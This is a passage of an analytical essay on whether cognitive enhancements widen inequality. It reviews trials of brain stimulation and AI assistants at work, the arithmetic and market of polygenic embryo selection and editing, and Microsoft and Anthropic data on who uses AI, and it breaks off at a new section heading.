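The neuroscientist Roi Cohen Kadosh has tested whether a weak, randomly varying current through the scalp helps people learn mathematics. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest experiment, which divided 72 healthy young adults into three equal groups. One group received the current over the front of the brain, in an area important for working memory. Another received it further back, in an area that helps people retrieve learned facts. The third wore the electrodes but got a sham treatment. For five days, everyone practised some problems that required an unfamiliar method of calculation and others that required only memorising answers.

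Stimulation over the front of the brain made people faster at calculating. In the statistical model, it cut a starting time of 3.2 seconds by about half a second, or 17%. It made no reliable difference to the memorised problems, and stimulation further back did not reliably help with either kind. The advantage seemed to shrink by about a twelfth of a second a day, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance. If the trend is real, the current may mostly have helped people early on.

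Stimulation helped people with a weak connection between the two brain areas. Zacharopoulos and colleagues had measured the strength of this connection with a scanner beforehand. In the sham group, people with a weak connection learned calculation more slowly than the rest. With stimulation, they did as well as people with stronger connections, or better. Dawn (2025) reports that the low performers' scores rose by 25% to 29% and that people who already did well gained nothing. The experiment measured how quickly people gave correct answers, so these are presumably gains in speed.

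This is compensation, but it would be misleading to call the people who benefited "low performers". According to Dawn, all 72 participants were students at Oxford. The result also held after Zacharopoulos and colleagues allowed for how good each person already was at mathematics, so who would benefit could be predicted from the brain scan but not from the maths score. The study doesn't show that the current would help a child who is failing at school. Some people may even do worse with it, since stimulation was associated with slower calculation among those whose connection strengthened most during the week.

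If these results hold up, drugs and electrical stimulation pose little threat to able people who go without them. Neither gave the strongest performers an extra lead, and if weaker performers caught up, able people would lose some relative position but nothing else.

### AI help that narrowed the gap

The best-known study of AI at work, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained very little. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that the quality of the most experienced agents' work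 occasionally fell. Each agent also gained more on rare problems than on familiar ones, which suggests that the assistant substituted for experience.

Alibaba tested a similar assistant on its shopping site Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer-service agents, about half of whom were randomly given an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Among the fifth with the highest earlier ratings, it lowered them by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. The scale's upper limit could hide an improvement among the strongest agents but couldn't make their ratings fall, so they do seem to have got worse.

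The top agents had not simply trusted bad suggestions. The top fifth used the assistant in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth. Agents at Taobao handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent about 27% more time away from each customer, attending to others. Their replies slowed, mostly late in a chat, after the assistant had finished helping. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Even these top agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the result is weak evidence about veterans.

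Ni and colleagues estimate that full use of the assistant would have raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 2.1 points on a scale of 1 to 5. That gain is suspiciously large for a tool that mostly helps with the opening of a conversation. Regression to the mean would also lift the ratings of agents picked for being badly rated. A comparison with equally low-rated agents who lacked the tool should remove this effect, but the direction of the result is still more credible than its size.

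Agents in one company are fairly alike because the company chose them all for the same job. To study a wider range of people, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

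People who had completed more than half of a degree outscored less educated people by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Scores with AI still varied widely, so the gap did not narrow just because everyone reached full marks. Part of the gap remained because more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised their work with it better.

### AI help that widened the gap

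In Kenya, stronger business owners got more from AI than weaker ones. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 for business advice. The published version found no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because it would have improved the weaker businesses' results.

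Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. For example, an assistant might suggest that two shopkeepers lower their prices. That would be good advice for one with a storeroom full of unsold goods but could ruin one who barely covers her costs, and each has to work out which position she is in.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, describe a similar result from a university debating competition. AI made stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and changed little for the others. Winning a debate is a positional good, so every extra win for a stronger debater was a loss for someone else. The article originally also cited a paper on AI in scientific research, but the magazine removed the reference after MIT said it had no confidence in the research.

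Compensation is still the more common finding. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap, in work such as advertising copy, legal work, consulting and taxi driving. The other three, which found that AI widened it, are the Kenyan experiment, the debating competition and a trial in investment analysis.

### Supplying answers and judging them

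Agrawal and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating prediction from judgement. Prediction is working out what is probably true or likely to happen, such as why a customer's refund is late. Judgement is deciding what matters and which suggestions are worth following. AI supplies what weaker workers lack when the differences between workers are mainly in prediction. But if workers differ in judgement, AI gives everyone many suggestions, and the people who can pick the good ones benefit most.

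This fits the customer-support and Kenyan results well. It also fits the Argentine result, because the email and documents contained everything a participant needed, so a good answer from the assistant required little selection. It fits the Taobao trial less well, because judgement should have helped the best agents, or at least protected them. Instead, they lost ground because their working habits changed, which neither category covers.

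Benzell and Myers show that the same tool can have opposite effects as it improves. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of her skills at the two. She hands a task to AI only if AI does it better. For example, a stronger worker might have a skill of 9 at analysis and 4 at dealing with clients, and a weaker one 4 and 1.

| What AI can do | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
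|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Analysis at level 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Analysis at level 36 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Analysis and clients, both at level 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

At level 9, AI improves the weaker worker's analysis but is no better than the stronger worker, so the weaker worker catches up a little. At level 36, it does the analysis for both of them, and they differ only in their skill with clients. Better analysis adds more to the output of the worker who is better with clients, so the gap in output becomes larger than it was without AI. The weaker worker has still tripled her output, and she now produces half as much as her colleague, up from a third. Whether she has fallen behind depends on whether her rent follows the difference in their pay or the ratio.

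Benzell and Myers suspect that most trials so far resemble the second row. AI was better than the weakest workers but not the best, and people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. In American data, math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.61. AI is now much more capable than it was in those trials, so more jobs may have moved to the third row.

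The pattern changes if the two skills do not go together, which may be common inside firms. Firms tend to hire people of similar overall quality, as in Kremer's model, so a colleague who is worse at analysis is probably better with clients. An analysis program could then let her overtake people who used to outperform her.

The model assumes that people use AI only when it helps, which requires them to tell good advice from bad. Benzell and Myers admit that this assumption matters, and the weaker Kenyan businesses are evidence against it.

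### When an agent does the work

The assistants in these trials gave advice or drafted text, whereas AI agents carry out whole tasks while people direct or supervise them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

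Knowledge of the subject still made a difference. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task, then compared users doing similar kinds of work. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as software passing its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions, and other users did so in 5% to 7%.

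Yet working as a programmer made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knew which rules a program had to enforce could get it written without knowing the programming language. The same agent therefore made up for a lack of coding skill and increased the advantage of understanding the problem. Most of that advantage came from basic competence in the subject, and deep mastery added little, which is encouraging for anyone who can learn the basics.

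These figures come from customers' use of a product, not from a randomized experiment. The model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who asks for tests and confirms that they passed will look both more expert and more successful, even if her program is no better than anyone else's. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in showing that knowledgeable users get more out of it.

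*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. For about half of them, an AI agent handled the routine chats, which were under a tenth of the total, while the worker watched and took over if necessary. Those chats became shorter, but customers rated them much lower. Workers did well when they took over because the agent had met a technical problem it could not solve. They did worse with customers who were already angry, and sent those customers fewer messages. Taking over before the customer lost patience worked better.

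Noticing trouble early takes judgement, so supervising an AI agent may favour people who have it. But if the agent seldom failed, they would have little to notice. In the last case of Benzell and Myers's model, AI does both tasks better than either worker, and the gap between the workers disappears. An employer who gets the same output from anyone will hire whoever is cheapest, or nobody, so the stronger worker loses the premium she earned for her skill and the weaker one gains no bargaining power from catching up.

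Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that trials of AI tools cannot detect an employer's decision to leave a post empty. Everyone in a trial has a job or a task to do, and the experimenter measures how well they do it. A trial could find that AI had made novices nearly as good as experts even as the company stopped hiring novices.

### The same help for an hour, or unequal help for life

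People worry about what happens when only some people are augmented, which a trial that offers the same tool to strong and weak performers doesn't directly test. The Argentine experiment provides some evidence, because its groups without AI show how people would do if they alone lacked it. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, relative to the average for less educated people without AI.

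| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

When both groups have AI, the gap between the more and less educated is 0.14. It grows to 1.38, two and a half times the gap without AI, if only the more educated have it, while the less educated lead by 0.69 if only they have it. Access to AI therefore mattered more than education on this task. The narrowing of gaps benefits only people who can get AI and are willing to use it, and the more AI helps weak performers, the more they lose by going without it.

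The task took participants about 21 minutes, however. Over a forty-year career, it would matter whether AI makes people more able or only does the work for them, which is how Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement from a tool. Cruces and colleagues tested this by taking the assistant away and asking everyone about the root cause of the business problem. Less educated people who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not, so they had kept some of the benefit. They still scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it.

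People who had used the assistant heavily but also worked hard themselves did much better without it than those who had let it do the work. But participants chose how hard to work, so those who worked hard may have been more interested in the problem. Cruces and colleagues also cite three other studies in which people who relied on AI in place of their own effort did worse when they later had to work without it. A small loss like this, repeated daily from the age of 15, could leave someone dependent on a tool whose price and quality other people control.

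Nobody is likely to run the forty-year version of these trials, because thousands of people would have to live without AI while others used it. Even short trials are becoming difficult to run. In August 2025 the research group METR began a new experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, who had to do some of their tasks without it. METR (2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that their absence probably makes the measured speedup too small.

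## Embryo selection and editing: how large a gap, and who buys it

Parents choose among embryos once, before the child is born. A child whose parents didn't choose can never catch up by the same route, unlike a developer who goes without AI for a trial and can use it again the next day. Even a small gain from selection might therefore matter if the same families took it generation after generation.

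### What the best of ten embryos gains

To build a polygenic score for IQ, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and check, one genetic variant at a time, whether carriers do slightly better than others. Variants more strongly linked to test results count for more in the score. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can score each one before the parents decide which to implant.

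The gain depends on how much the embryos differ. Siblings have half as much genetic variance among them as unrelated people do. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ across the population, the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R*²/2) points. On average, the best of five embryos lies 1.16 of these standard deviations above the couple's average, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of twenty 1.87. If *E*(*n*) stands for that number,

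gain = *E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

With ten embryos and an *R*² of 0.15, the standard deviation is 4.1 points and the gain is about 6. Extra embryos soon add little. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, calculates that it would take about 1,000 embryos to double the gain from ten.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues checked this kind of arithmetic with simulated embryos in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and mixed each pair's DNA as reproduction would. The genetic score they used explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, compared with 3.4 from the formula, and choosing the best of five gained about 2.5, compared with 2.6.

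Scores have improved since then. One company that sells a cognitive score tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, after excluding them from the data used to build the score. The score explained 16.4% of the variation in a short reasoning test among people from different families. The link was about 12% weaker within families, and the company found a similar link among 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 or 10.

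The British test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the result. Correcting for this noise raises the genetic score's estimated accuracy, which is reasonable because parents care about their child's actual ability. But the correction assumes that the 13 questions measure the same ability as a full IQ test. The table applies the formula to each result.

| Accuracy of the score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
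|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% of variation, as in 2019 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 15% of variation | 4.8 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| British siblings, test as taken | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| British siblings, corrected for noise | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Nobody outside the company can fully check the last two rows, because the company keeps its method secret to protect its product. One peer reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the work for that reason. The company also built a score from published data, and that score was also predictive within families, so the general pattern is easier to trust than the exact accuracy.

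Estimates of how good such scores could become also differ. *Science fictions* puts the limit at about 6 points from ten embryos, because a large study of siblings found that common variants directly account for 14% of the variation in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older cost-benefit analysis, starts from 33% and gets 9 points. The 33% comes from comparing unrelated people, so it includes variants that are more common in educated families but don't affect the child's IQ. The 14% isn't corrected for error in the tests, so the true limit is probably between the two estimates.

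### Why real parents get less

A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, not ten. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined 310 cycles with 1,722 embryos, an average of about 5.6 per cycle. The number falls as women get older, so a couple who save for ten years to afford treatment may have fewer embryos to choose from.

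Some embryos also never become babies. If each transfer had an even chance of leading to a birth, parents with five embryos would get the top-scoring one only about half the time and would otherwise move down the list. At an *R*² of 0.15, their average gain would fall from 4.8 points to 2.7.

*Questions and answers on our paper*, from the Carmi Lab, one of the groups behind the 2019 study, adds that parents will probably care about more than one trait. If they gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated trait, the gain in each would fall by about 30%. Couples also tend to resemble each other, which leaves less variation among their embryos. Selecting for a high score can have unwanted effects too, since genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. The company found no sign of more autistic traits among American children with high scores, but it would need data on more siblings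 to be sure.

Part of a score can also reflect a family's circumstances rather than a child's genes. If educated parents both pass on certain variants and read to their children, the variants will seem to raise test scores even if only the reading does. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score is useless for choosing among them. *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories* (2026) found, in 12,871 families with genetic data for both parents and a child, that the link between the child's education score and years of schooling fell by about 25% after allowing for the parents' scores. *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* found that the usual statistical corrections don't reliably remove such errors, so a seller has to test each score on siblings.

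Most genetic data come from people of European descent, and scores work less well for everybody else. The company's score kept about 66% of its strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the second group included only 136 children. A gain of 6 points would shrink to about 4 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, by the same blogger as *Science fictions*, reports an even steeper fall for an earlier score, which explained 2.6% of the variation in IQ in a British sample and 0.6% among people from Poland. Even if the service were free for everyone, it would widen gaps between ethnic groups.

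Parents who get the average gain may never notice it. Karavani and colleagues imagine an average couple choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ would be 106, but the likely range would run from 88 to 125, even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The same researchers also studied height in large families with grown-up children, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

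### The 14-point claim

Komando (2026) reported in November 2026 that Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, said its latest model could find a 14-point difference in IQ between embryos (*A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) gives the figure as 14.3 points among ten embryos.

As Komando explains, this is the distance from the worst embryo to the best. Parents who don't select get a random embryo, not the worst one, so the gain from selecting is about half that, or 7 points. For a gain of that size, the formula requires a score that explains about 19% of the variation in IQ. That is close to what the other company's results imply after the correction for noise, so the claim is not absurd, but it relies on the most favourable assumptions at every step. Komando also cites an outside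 analysis that puts the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points, which would require a score that explains only about 9% of the variation.

Nucleus had already faced similar criticism when it planned to sell IQ predictions to adults. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* criticized the company for not explaining how its predictor worked or offering evidence that it was accurate. At the time, the best public genetic score for IQ explained about 3% of the variation, and a score built for education explained about 6%. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. The sample report on Nucleus's website is far more modest, and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, describes a picture of a phone that lists a child's likely traits, including "IQ: +2 points".

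### What a small shift does to two groups

Chance makes 6 IQ points hard to see in one child, but it averages out over thousands of children. Suppose everyone in one group gained the same number of points, nobody in another group gained any, and both groups otherwise had the usual spread of IQs. The overlap is the share of area that the two groups' bell curves have in common when drawn on the same axis.

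| Difference in average IQ | Overlap | How many times as many people exceed IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 93% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 7 | 82% | 4.2 |
| 14 | 64% | 14 |

With a 6-point gap in average IQ, the two groups would be hard to tell apart in everyday life. If one person were picked at random from each, the unselected person would have the higher IQ about 39% of the time. But a small shift in the average puts many more people above a high threshold, because the IQ distribution falls steeply at the top. About 13 unselected people in 10,000 exceed an IQ of 145, compared with 47 in 10,000 after a 6-point gain. A profession that recruited only from this range would look very unequal even though the two groups were similar overall.

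The last row describes two groups whose averages differ by 14 points. Under the Nucleus claim, that gap would arise only if one group always implanted its best embryo and the other always its worst.

Few positions of power require an IQ of 145. The top earners in the Nordic data averaged about 115, and a 6-point gain would make people only 1.7 times as likely to score above that level. The selected group is also small, since IVF accounts for about 2% of American births, according to Komando. If all of those children had the full 6-point gain, 100,000 births would include about nine selected people with an IQ above 145 and about 132 unselected ones.

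Among the British siblings, those with higher cognitive scores had more education, higher-status jobs and higher family incomes, though the company found no clear link with happiness or satisfaction at work. If the income link holds for embryos, choosing the best of ten would move an otherwise average child from the middle of the income distribution to about the 55th percentile. An unselected person would therefore lose a little relative position, but these figures give no reason to think her living standard would fall.

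### The market in 2026

Genomic Prediction began selling polygenic embryo screening for disease risk in 2019. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the early companies refused to predict traits such as height and IQ, although their technology could easily have done so. Nucleus then arranged for Genomic Prediction's customers to send it their raw data, and used the data to predict these traits. Within about a month, Herasight entered the market with its own IQ predictor.

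Nucleus charges about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos, or about $40,000 for a plan that includes IVF. Orchid, which focuses on disease, charges $2,500 per embryo, or $25,000 for ten. *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026), a programme about Herasight's service, implies a similar price. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports a Herasight scientist's claim that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points. Based on the figures in the first table, a gain that large would require about twenty embryos and the correction for noise.

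A couple that already needs IVF can add a score for $6,000. A fertile couple would also have to pay for the IVF, which starts at around $15,000 a cycle, and the woman would undergo an invasive procedure with some risk to her health, for a few IQ points that may not appear. Most early buyers are therefore likely to be people who were having IVF anyway, along with families who fear a particular disease. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) notes that Nucleus also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, which will matter far more to some of those families than the IQ score.

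Advertising may widen the market. In autumn 2025 Nucleus filled a New York subway station with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel thinks such offers make selection seem like part of responsible parenting, so that parents who never wanted it worry that they have failed their child. A couple who paid for selection could not be sure that it had made any difference.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports similar warnings from other professional societies. Nucleus says that its product is based on validated research and that clinics across the United States already use it.

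### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that two parents produce, while editing could add variants that neither parent carries, so the largest possible effect of editing is much greater.

In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had changed genes in early human embryos by base editing, which alters single letters of DNA. The technique damaged the chromosomes far less than CRISPR-Cas9 had in earlier experiments. Dieter Egli, who led the work, told reporters that it isn't ready for making babies. D'Agostino notes that Nucleus's chief clinical officer was a co-author of the study, and that Sam Altman has backed Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing. Investors in embryo selection and AI are therefore taking an interest in editing, though nobody is selling edited embryos.

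Even with better editing tools, scientists would also need to know which letters of DNA to change to raise intelligence. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so genetic studies usually link IQ to a stretch of DNA without identifying which letter in it makes the difference. This hardly matters for selection, because an embryo that inherits the stretch gets the right letter along with the rest, but an editor has to change that letter and no other. Suppose each correct edit added 0.1 IQ points and scientists guessed the right letter one time in five. A gain of 6 points would then take 300 edits, and 240 of them would do nothing useful and might do harm. Single-gene diseases are a far easier target, because doctors often know which letter is wrong.

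### Whether buyers could become a caste

The fear of a genetic upper class doesn't depend on the first generation gaining much. Darnovsky and Hosman (2017), in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, warn that engineering future children could create new forms of inequality and conflict. The argument, which Silver's GenRich illustrate, goes like this:

1. Rich parents buy their children a genetic advantage.
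2. The children inherit the family's money as well, and pass the genes on to their own children.
3. They mostly marry people like themselves, so marriage doesn't dilute the advantage.
4. Each generation buys a further gain, until the groups hardly overlap.

The third step matters most. Suppose every generation of a family gains 6 points by selection and the rest of the population never selects. A child receives half of each parent's genes, so buyers who always marry people with no advantage lose half of their accumulated gain each generation, while buyers who always marry each other keep all of it.

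*Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* reports a correlation of 0.23 between partners' IQs and 0.48 between their years of education. A correlation of 0.23 means that someone whose IQ is 10 points above average has a partner whose IQ is, on average, 2.3 points above average. The table counts all of that resemblance as genetic, which favors the caste argument.

| How alike partners are | Advantage after 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | Eventual limit |
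|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 12 |
| As alike as partners are in IQ | 6 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 16 |
| As alike as partners are in education | 6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 23 |
| Buyers marry only buyers | 6 | 18 | 30 | None |

With ordinary marriage patterns, the advantage levels off between about 16 and 23 points. That would be a serious inequality, but many unselected people would still be cleverer than the average buyer. The groups would overlap by only a tenth if their averages were about 49 points apart. Buyers who married only each other would need eight generations, or some 240 years, to reach that gap, a little before Silver's date of 2350. Few groups have married only among themselves for that long without strict religious or legal rules.

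The model also assumes that the same families keep buying the technology for centuries, which probably exaggerates the danger, and that the technology never improves, which probably understates it.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that a split into two groups would probably be quite bad, but he thinks it unlikely, at least for a few generations. He expects a continuum of ability because parents' aims would vary and their control would be imprecise. He roughly estimates that genetic choice can currently affect only about 20% of what determines IQ. Uptake would be slow and visible, which would give people time to respond. The gains would also have a ceiling for some decades, which would let latecomers catch up.

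The record so far supports him on speed. Seven years after the first commercial test, only a small share of births involve testing. Visibility has had less effect, since the companies still sell the tests even though the main American doctors' organisation says clinics should not use them.

Varied aims and imprecise control would make the groups harder to tell apart, but their averages would still differ. A university that admitted the top 1% of applicants would take a disproportionate number of selected children, whether or not anyone could identify them. The difficulty of identifying them does have a social benefit, because an employer who can't tell who was selected can't easily refuse to hire everyone else.

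His argument is weakest for the technology he would most like to see. If stronger methods gave a child 30 extra IQ points, the selected and unselected groups would overlap by only 32% within one generation, and selected people would be more than a hundred times as likely to have an IQ above 145. Genetic gains would no longer build up slowly enough to protect unselected people, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the price fell.

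Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong selection could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 an embryo. He thinks none of the necessary inputs has to be expensive, and he blames much of the current cost of IVF on regulation and overpriced drugs. At $5,000, many families in rich countries could afford it, perhaps with a loan, but $25,000 would still exclude most people. The price may fall slowly, however, since an IVF cycle still costs about $15,000 decades after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

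### Bans, vouchers and open science

Darnovsky and Hosman wrote in 2017 that more than 40 countries formally prohibited changes to the genes of future generations. Such laws can stop editing but not the ranking of embryos, which changes no genes and, Carmi Lab notes, is legal in the United States. A government could forbid clinics to offer IQ scores, which would end the subway advertisements but might achieve little else. Nucleus has already shown that parents can have a clinic test embryos for disease and then send the raw data to another company, possibly in another country. Richer and better-informed parents would find this easiest, so a ban might reduce the number of buyers while increasing the share who are rich and well informed.

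A moratorium suits editing better than selection. An edit needs a laboratory and a willing doctor, and a regulator can monitor both. The pause could end once researchers had shown that they can edit embryos without damaging them, although nobody could know how the children would fare until some had been born. A moratorium on selection that waited for proof that selected children turn out cleverer would last about twenty years. Tests on adult siblings could provide indirect evidence now if companies had to publish them, and regulators could require advertisements to match the results.

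Governments could also pay for access. Benson-Tilsen favours a general voucher that parents could spend on any genetic choice or none, because a voucher only for higher IQ would let the state decide what kinds of people should be born. Vouchers for 100,000 births would cost $4 billion at today's price of about $40,000 for IVF and scoring, or $500 million if the price fell to $5,000. While the gain is only a few IQ points, most governments could probably do more for children's abilities by spending the money on schools or nutrition, but that would change if a treatment gave 30 points.

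He opposes nationalising the clinics and would rather governments fund research that anyone can use, discourage monopolies, and push inventors to license their patents. Publishing the scores would make the calculation almost free, though parents would still have to pay for IVF. Open research could also bring in more data from people of African and Asian descent. Without that data, their children would gain less from a voucher.

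Someone who discussed the idea with him suggested, half seriously, allocating places by lottery if supply were limited. A lottery would stop the rich from buying every place, but it would be fair only if all kinds of families entered. Parents who object to choosing embryos would not enter, so their children would be left out, as they would be under a voucher scheme.

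## Who has AI tools and brain implants today

Roughly a billion people already use AI tools, while only a few dozen have a Neuralink implant, all of them in trials. Embryo selection can't help an adult who is looking for work now, but she can use a chatbot today and may one day be offered a brain implant.

### Who uses AI tools

Microsoft publishes the widest count of AI use, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, code or images on request). In the second quarter of 2026, the worldwide share was 18.8%, up from 17.8% in the first, according to สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, and Thailand had 13.4%. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

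The table shows figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), along with the second-quarter figures. The "Global North" is mostly rich countries and the "Global South" mostly poorer ones.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
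| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this gap as widening, and it is when measured in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level. When a technology takes off first in rich countries, the gap in percentage points usually grows until those countries run out of new users. The figures so far are as consistent with that pattern as with a permanent divide.

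Microsoft's figures also show that most people in rich countries are unaugmented in this respect. Two thirds of working-age Americans did not use generative AI in the second quarter, although nearly all of them could get online. Some must have decided against it, and others may have seen no use for it. Microsoft measures use but not the reasons for it, so its figures cannot separate people who decline AI from people who can't get it.

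In poorer countries, access explains much more. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity or an internet connection, and finds that the gap grows sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000. Language matters too. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for a model to learn from, use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict.

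Japan shows how much AI use can grow when models get better at the local language. On one standard test, OpenAI's March 2023 model scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. On a harder version in August 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of Japanese people using AI rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft also credits new national policies, so language probably wasn't the only cause. Still, improving a model's Swahili could help some users more than cutting its price.

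#### What the counts miss

Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised records of activity on its own systems, then adjusts for internet access, population and devices that run other companies' software. The estimates must depend mostly on these adjustments in many poor countries, where people go online by phone and seldom use a Windows computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also does not account for how much people use AI, so someone who asks for one recipe in three months counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all night.

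Anthropic's *Economic Research* measures the amount of use instead, though only of Claude. It found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person had 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country five times as rich as another would use Claude about three times as much per person. Microsoft finds that the share of people who use AI is less than twice as high in the North as in the South. The two companies cover different products, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that countries differ more in heavy use than in occasional use.

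The gap between countries in Claude use is also growing. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use, adjusted for population, up from 45% three months earlier. Inside the United States, by contrast, the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% in the six months to February. Anthropic expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. States share a language, a currency and good connections, so this is about the easiest case for catching up.

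Neither company compares graduates with people who left school early, or the young with the old. Anthropic does estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand what people type to Claude. The average fell from 12.2 to 11.9 between November 2025 and February 2026, and the typical task moved towards slightly lower-paid work. That could mean less specialised people are joining, but experts asking everyday questions would also lower the average. In most kinds of task, understanding Claude's replies takes about one more year of schooling than understanding the requests (Anthropic, 2026), which may put off the people with the least education.

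Anthropic's survey in the same June report does not represent the general public either, as the company says. About 30% of the 9,700 people it analysed worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, which excludes people who tried AI, found it useless and gave up. They are among the people most at risk of being left behind.

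### What happened with the internet

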